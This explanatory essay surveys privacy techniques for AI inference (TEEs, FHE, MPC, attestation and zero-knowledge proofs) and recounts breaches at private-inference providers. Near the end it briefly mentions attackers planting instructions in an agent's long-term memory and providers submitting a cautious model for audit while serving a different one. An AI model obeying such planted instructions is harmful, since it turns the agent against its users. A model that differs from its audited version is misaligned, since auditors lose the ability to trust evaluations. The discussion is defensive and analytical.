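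The strongest argument for the vendors' position is that the machines sit in guarded buildings. The Ritual engineer's essay says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. A stranger with an interposer would not get near a server, and an employee who installed one would risk being seen or leaving traces.

Security researcher Bruce Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". A data centre's guards work for its operator, the party the user wanted to avoid trusting. De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who could gain physical access, including rogue technicians, anyone who handles the hardware in transit, and governments with the legal power to compel access.

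Each side has a point about a different adversary. A TEE in a well-run data centre still protects a prompt from other customers, from remote hackers who take over the host, and from most curious employees. It does not reliably protect the prompt from a cloud provider that decides, or is ordered, to read it. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying its real purpose is "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". At current interposer prices, the main deterrent would be the damage to the provider's reputation.

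### Proof of location and custody

Ordinary attestation identifies the chip and the software but not the machine's location. The Ritual engineer points out that anyone can run Google's published firmware on a TDX machine in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google's cloud. This matters most for networks that let strangers contribute machines, because people who keep a machine at home can spend as long as they like attacking it.

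Several proposals would add the missing information. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) concerns evidence that a virtual machine runs in a known data centre, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines in its custody. In Intel's version, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, identified by a number that already appears in each attestation report. A user who receives a report can then look for a signature from a company they trust. If somebody resets the processor, its number changes and old endorsements stop working. Intel had not released the tools for these endorsements when the essay appeared.

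According to the essay, Google signed no such statement for TDX or SEV-SNP, though it was reportedly working on one. Microsoft's Azure signs one, but users cannot verify that the machine's intermediate software matches Microsoft's published source code. Amazon's Nitro system combines everything in one easily checked signature, but it lacks the memory encryption of Intel's and AMD's TEEs and does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

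These endorsements would stop a forger who has stolen an attestation key from a machine at home, provided that users accept only endorsed processors. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which users list the individual processors they accept. Neither version would stop the operator, because users are checking the operator's own signature. Location proofs usefully clarify whom the user is trusting, but relying on them means accepting most of Schneier's argument.

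### Private inference as a service

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already advertise TEE-based inference, and Cohere offers it through Model Vault. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Anthropic has published a design with Pattern Labs.

In the arrangement Miller describes, both users and outsiders can check the service. An auditor can compare the attested program's fingerprint with that of the public source code. Public logs keep old attestations and code changes, so people can later check what ran on a given day. The GPU is harder to inspect. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's confidential mode as proprietary and highly complex, so even an auditor has to trust part of the system without checking it.

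Miller's article covers two November incidents in which the attackers did not need to break the hardware. In the first, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them, "apparently" including Phala. Phala's incident report traces part of the attack to a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. The breached server was also running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller thinks a TEE "used properly" should have stopped the exploit.

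Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's TEE through SGLang, an open-source program that serves models. NEAR AI's report identifies a flaw in SGLang as the root cause. Miller adds that NEAR AI had never set the password that should have protected the vulnerable function, and that a bug in NEAR AI's own proxy let the attacker reach it. Attestation could not have prevented this, because the flaw was in the attested program. An outside company, teemoon, had flagged the missing password in August but missed the two other steps that made the attack possible.

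The third case is a reported weakness rather than an observed theft. A researcher using the name KTibow found that the key for encrypting Venice's answers is sent outside the encrypted part of the request. Venice's server rewrites the unencrypted part of every request, so an insider, or someone who breached the server, could substitute their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed this.

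These cases suggest that a customer should worry about configuration and code before interposers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack. All three services use this toolkit, directly or through their suppliers. He knows of no bug bounty that covers any of the private inference providers. The cases are little evidence of how TEE services compare with ordinary ones, whose failures are harder for outsiders to see.

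### FHE and MPC in everyday use

Nobody sells FHE inference for large language models on a comparable scale. The consumer uses are small, fixed calculations. iPhones, for example, use homomorphic encryption to look up an incoming phone number in a server's database without revealing it to the server. They also use it to recognise landmarks in photos. The phone runs the neural network that turns the picture into a list of numbers, and the server only compares the encrypted list with its database. Google's open-source compiler HEIR makes such programs easier to write by translating ordinary code, including small neural networks, into FHE.

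Official uses of MPC are similarly modest. During the Covid-19 pandemic, phones in the United States split statistics about exposure alerts into two shares, sending one to the non-profit Internet Security Research Group and the other to the National Cancer Institute. Each organisation added up its own shares, which is easy to do with secret shares, unlike multiplication, and the two sums together gave health authorities the totals.

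Collusion is the most obvious way to break such a system. If the two organisations had pooled their shares, they could have read every phone's report without any user noticing. A hacker who breached both, or a court with power over both, could have done the same. MPC has no equivalent of attestation to show users whether the parties are keeping their shares apart.

FHE has a less obvious weakness. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that CKKS can lose its secret key if the user shares exact decrypted results. In simplified form, a ciphertext is a pair $(a, b)$ with

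$$b = -as + m,$$

where $s$ is the secret key and $m$ is the message plus a little noise. Decryption computes $m = b + as$. The server already has $a$ and $b$, so if it also learns the exact $m$, it knows $as = m - b$ and can usually solve for $s$. The noise was supposed to hide the key, but the decrypted result includes it. A user who keeps the results private is safe from this attack, and one who has to share them can add fresh noise first. An app that sends exact results back to the server is not safe, even if the server follows the protocol perfectly.

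Weak parameters would be worse in that a server could decrypt every prompt it had stored if the lattice problem turned out to be easier than expected at the chosen size. Faulty code could have the same effect, for instance by generating predictable keys.

Few people have reported such failures in deployed FHE or MPC, but this is weak evidence of safety. The flaw in Venice's encryption shows why. Suppose that each reviewer had a 30% chance of spotting it, independently of the others. The chance that all four would miss it is

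$$0.7^4 \approx 0.24,$$

so four clean reviews would be unsurprising even with a serious flaw in plain view. Encrypted language models have had much less scrutiny than that from people with something to gain, because they are research prototypes with no customers' secrets to steal. The mathematics underneath is in better shape, since cryptographers have studied lattice problems for decades. That record does not extend to the GPU code, the parameter choices or the apps built around them.

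## Why the Consortium calls the techniques complementary, and what proofs and combined designs show

TEEs are fast but rely on the hardware being secure, while FHE needs no special hardware but doesn't detect a server that runs the wrong computation. The Confidential Computing Consortium argues that such techniques are "often complementary" and can provide stronger security together. Some combinations do, but in others an attacker only has to break the weaker technique.

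### The consortium's comparison

The Confidential Computing Consortium's technical white paper rates TEEs against homomorphic encryption and Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which are small chips that protect keys. These are its main ratings for TEEs and homomorphic encryption:

| Property | TEE | Homomorphic encryption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data confidentiality | Yes | Yes |
| Data integrity | Yes | Yes, subject to code integrity |
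| Code integrity | Yes | No |
| Code confidentiality | Yes, but may require work | No |
| Attestability | Yes | No |
| Programmability | Yes | Partial ("circuits") |
| Computation speed | High to medium | Low |
| Data size limits | Medium | Low |
| Scaling out across machines | More work | Yes |
| Combining several data sets | Yes | Very limited |

The argument depends on code integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with the program. Homomorphic encryption cannot guarantee code integrity, but a TEE can attest to the program it runs, so running the encrypted computation inside a TEE should provide the missing guarantee. However, the white paper warns that combinations of these techniques "generally lower performance and scalability".

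The "Medium" rating understates how much data TEEs can now handle, since Asad and Grunseid ran a 397-billion-weight model in one. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains the extra work needed to keep code confidential. A processor can only start an unencrypted program, so the owner must start with a small public program that fetches the secret part from encrypted storage. Model weights can be loaded the same way.

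The table has no column for MPC and mentions it only beside the row on combining data sets, where TEEs get a "yes". A shorter white paper by the Confidential Computing Consortium (2022) presents "multi-party computing" as a use for TEEs. In its example, hospitals combine radiology data inside a TEE to train a model that detects brain tumours. This does the same job as MPC, but the hospitals have to trust the chip maker and the attested program. The consortium still promotes this approach in its blueprint for a "Collaborative Confidential Clean Room", which it lists among its *White Papers & Reports*. Neither comparison includes zero-knowledge proofs.

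Sardar and Fetzer (2023) argue in *Confidential computing and related technologies* that the consortium's definitions are ambiguous and its comparison neither scientific nor fair. A TEE, for example, must offer "a level of assurance", but the consortium doesn't specify which level. The diagram in the consortium's white paper counts TPMs as TEEs, although the table shows that they protect only keys.

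Their most important objection is that the table compares the techniques against different attackers. FHE users don't have to trust the processor's maker, the operating system or the hypervisor, but TEE users have to trust at least some of these. A "no" in the table can also be harmless. For instance, if the server is honest-but-curious, the user of an encrypted service may not need attestation.

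Sardar and Fetzer reviewed version 1.2 of the white paper, whose definition of confidential computing left out attestation. Version 1.3 added the word "attested" but kept the ratings. The white paper's threat model covers only TEEs, so the main objection stands. TEEs and FHE get the same "yes" for confidentiality, even though an attacker can defeat some TEEs with $159 of parts and nobody knows how to solve the lattice problems behind FHE.

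The consortium has an interest in the result, since it describes itself in its *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035* as a group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers that aims to speed up the adoption of TEEs. Some members also have other interests. *Pioneering privacy with industry leaders*, for example, explains why the MPC company Partisia joined. But the consortium's recent publicity is less even-handed than its white papers. Its executive director, Mike Bursell, wrote in the June 2026 newsletter that confidential computing is "the only way to secure your data against the myriad attackers", which contradicts the consortium's view that the techniques are complementary.

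The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) is more careful, acknowledging that TEEs do not protect against flaws in the software inside them or against every physical attack. The consortium was updating its technical white paper in May 2026.

The comparison shows that FHE needs something else to guarantee integrity, but this doesn't have to be a TEE. A zero-knowledge proof could guarantee integrity without requiring trust in a chip maker, so leaving proofs out of the comparison makes TEEs look more necessary than they are. Some experts also expect FHE to replace TEEs eventually. Andreoletti and colleagues describe a path from today's TEEs to designs that add cryptography, and then to FHE. The Swiss NCSC's *Technology brief* describes FHE as the likely long-term solution.

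### Attestation and proofs of inference

Laura Martinez, the consortium's outreach chair, writes in *Agentic AI Security Is Moving Fast* (2026) that attestation makes confidential computing different from "every other privacy-enhancing technology" because it proves security instead of claiming it. Attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded a particular program, and the user must infer from this that the answer is correct. A zero-knowledge proof shows directly that an answer follows from a given input and the committed weights. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly distinguishes proof that an agent runs specific code from proof that a specific model produced an output.

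When malicious code ran inside NEAR AI's TEE in November, a zero-knowledge proof for each answer would have exposed any answers the attacker changed, but it would not have kept the prompts secret. Proofs would also remain reliable if someone stole an attestation key, because checking them does not depend on a secret inside the provider's hardware.

However, these proofs are slow to generate. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, took 388.3 seconds to prove one inference with Llama-2-7B. The proof was 183 kB and took 2.36 seconds to check. Attestation normally happens when a session starts, so it adds no comparable delay to each answer.

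The same paper proposes a much faster scheme. The provider commits to every intermediate value of the computation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then opens only the values along a path through the network. Checking them takes 12.44 milliseconds, but the proof grows to about 3.4 MB. The proof also reveals the weights along the path, which a zero-knowledge proof would hide.

Spot checks like this usually give a weaker guarantee. In a simplified version, suppose that a fraction $f$ of the values are wrong and the user checks $k$ of them at random. The chance of finding an error is

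$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

If half the values are wrong, 100 checks will almost certainly find an error. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to about 10%. A provider that skips most of the work is therefore much easier to catch than one that changes a few values to influence a particular answer.

*NanoZK* (2026) keeps full proofs but divides them by layer. Hashes link each layer's output to the next layer's input, so the provider cannot prove the layers on unrelated data. Each layer's proof is about 6.9 KB in models that represent a token with up to 768 numbers, compared with 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. Separate machines can prove the layers at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest proof, but the provider still pays for all the work.

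### Training certificates and attested audits

In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell (2025) proposed extending attestation to the whole life of a model. The developer would put the data sets and training program in a TEE, whose hardware signs a hash of the contents. That signed hash becomes a certificate, which the developer embeds in the trained model. When the model runs in another TEE, the hardware issues a second certificate, which also protects the user's connection. Bursell argues that a user could then trace an answer back to the original data.

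A training certificate has to remain trustworthy for as long as people use the model. Anyone who later extracts an attestation key from a training machine could issue a certificate for a training run that never happened. A public log that records certificates when they are issued would make such forgeries easier to spot. A certificate also can't show whether somebody poisoned the data before training. The consortium is funding work on part of this problem. According to its *$91,000 in Grants* announcement, a system called Deko would let users check which inputs and policies produced a data set.

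Zero-knowledge proofs of training would avoid relying on attestation keys. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates their cost for models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. The researchers did not prove a complete training run. They timed individual operations on synthetic numbers, using a single 512-token sequence, and added up the times for each model. Proving every step of training on a trillion tokens would mean covering

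$$\frac{10^{12}}{512} \approx 2\ \text{billion}$$

such sequences. Other users' work on the same machine also slowed some tests by up to 70 times. The provider has to commit to the released weights only once, but each new audit needs fresh commitments to the intermediate values.

Auditing a finished model is more practical. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside a TEE, so that the auditor can test the model without exposing the weights or the test data. The attestation links the score to that model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes earlier work that used TEEs to certify a model's performance, fairness and safety scores because zero-knowledge proofs required too much computation. The Confidential Computing Consortium reported in August 2026 that Google DeepMind is testing a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential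 benchmarks with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and others.

Users still need to know that the provider serves the model that auditors tested, because a company could submit a cautious model for testing and offer customers a different one. Either the service's attestation would need to include the same fingerprint of the weights as the audit, or the provider would need to prove that each answer came from the weights it committed to for the audit.

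Neither method can prove that a model is safe. An attested audit shows that a particular model got a particular score on a benchmark, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the provider did the arithmetic correctly. But the benchmark may be a poor measure of safety, or the model may behave badly on prompts outside it. At the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026, Intel's Raghu Yeluri pointed out that an AI agent can run exactly the right code and still be corrupted by what it reads. For example, an attacker could plant instructions in the agent's long-term memory that take effect much later.

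### TEEs that prepare random material for MPC

A TEE can generate the large single-use keys that some MPC protocols need, so the parties do not have to find an independent dealer to do it.

Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues (2020) built such a system, Otak, in *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*. Two cloud providers run the model using MPC, and TEEs only help with the preparation. The trusted code is 1,300 lines long. Earlier TEE-based systems had 14.6 to 29.2 times as much, or roughly 19,000 to 38,000 lines, which could contain many more bugs.

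A newer design, trusted DFA, puts a small protected module beside each server's GPU to create keys as the computation needs them. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduces the data the parties exchange in advance for BERT-Base from 17.1 GB to 0.1 GB, and the time per input on a local network from 18.8 seconds to 1.42 seconds.

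The speed comes at a price, because whoever creates the random numbers can use them to uncover the inputs. In the multiplication example from the first section, the parties published $d = 742$. This was safe because $u = 300$ was secret, but a module that generated $u$ could compute

$$742 + 300 = 1{,}042,$$

which reduces to the secret input, 42. The server's operator can see $d$, so one who breaks the module can recover the input without the other party's help. Two operators who collude can instead combine their shares and leave the modules alone. An attacker therefore needs to defeat only one of the two protections. Otak reduces the hardware risk by dividing the preparation among TEEs from different makers.

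### MPC parties in TEEs from different makers

Putting each MPC party inside a TEE can force an attacker to defeat both protections. The Communications of the ACM article describes a system that the messaging service Signal and the author's research group developed to help users recover secret keys. The system runs MPC across different types of enclaves on three clouds. Operators who want to pool their shares must first break into their own enclaves, and an attacker who breaks one maker's enclave gets only one party's share.

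This design does not rely entirely on either non-collusion or sound hardware. Colluding operators learn nothing as long as the enclaves remain secure, and if the enclaves fail, the data stay private unless enough operators pool their shares to reconstruct them.

How much this helps depends on how many shares an attacker needs and whether the enclaves have the same weaknesses. Suppose that an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each of three enclaves, independently of the others. The chance of breaking all three is

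$$0.1^3 = 0.1\%.$$

If any two are enough, it rises to 2.8%. Breaches are probably not independent, though, because TEE.fail defeated both Intel's and AMD's protections with the same kind of equipment. The parties may also run the same MPC software, in which case a single bug could expose every share.

The combined system is at least as slow as the MPC inside it. This is acceptable for key recovery, a small, specialised task, but a chatbot built this way would have the delay of systems such as PUMA, which took about five minutes per token. At the 2026 summit, Apple's Ivan Krstić demonstrated a related approach for AI services, in which several vendors share control so that users don't have to rely completely on one hardware supplier.

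### Masked or encrypted data with a separate integrity check

A third approach lets an untrusted machine compute on hidden data while a separate component checks the results. Xue and colleagues extend trusted DFA this way in VIGOR-DFA, where the GPU computes on secret shares and the protected module checks the results before releasing them. The check is needed because the module's attestation covers only the module's own program, not whether the GPU multiplied correctly.

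The check attaches a tag to each secret value $x$:

$$\text{tag}(x)=\alpha x,$$

where $\alpha$ is a secret key. The GPU works on shares of both the value and the tag. If it adds an error $e$ to the value, it also has to add $\alpha e$ to the tag, which it can't calculate without knowing $\alpha$. VIGOR-DFA uses three independent tags and numbers modulo $p = 2^{61}-1$. Across as many as $2^{32}$ checked batches, the chance of missing an error is at most about

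$$2^{32}\left(\frac{2}{p}\right)^3 \approx 2^{-148}.$$

VIGOR-DFA runs BERT-Base in an estimated 3.83 seconds on a local network, about 2.7 times as long as trusted DFA, which lacks VIGOR-DFA's check. A comparable MPC system that gets its keys from an outside dealer takes 43.9 seconds. Sending the keys accounts for 37.6 of those seconds, and without that step VIGOR-DFA would be only 1.6 times as fast as the MPC system. These times come from a performance model, not a finished chip.

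With VIGOR-DFA, users no longer have to trust the GPU, its driver or the host's operating system to compute correctly. They still have to trust the modules, which see the inputs, so an attacker who breaks a single module can read the data. The security proof also assumes that an attacker controls at most one of the two hosts. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that secret sharing adds no formal confidentiality for the nonlinear functions in this setup. Computing those functions directly inside the modules would be slightly faster, at 3.82 seconds. For privacy, the design is closer to a very small TEE than to two independent layers of protection.

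Running FHE inside a TEE would separate the protections more cleanly, because someone who broke the TEE could change the answer but still not decrypt the prompt. The integrity check would also indirectly protect privacy, because without it a malicious server could corrupt part of a computation and watch whether the user complains or retries, which may reveal something about the hidden data.

No published system appears to do this for a large language model, but the added delay could be small. If a TEE added 3% to the 366 seconds that Themis takes to process a prompt, the user would wait another 11 seconds. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the dependence on hardware, but if it multiplied the work by 1,000, the same prompt would take more than four days.
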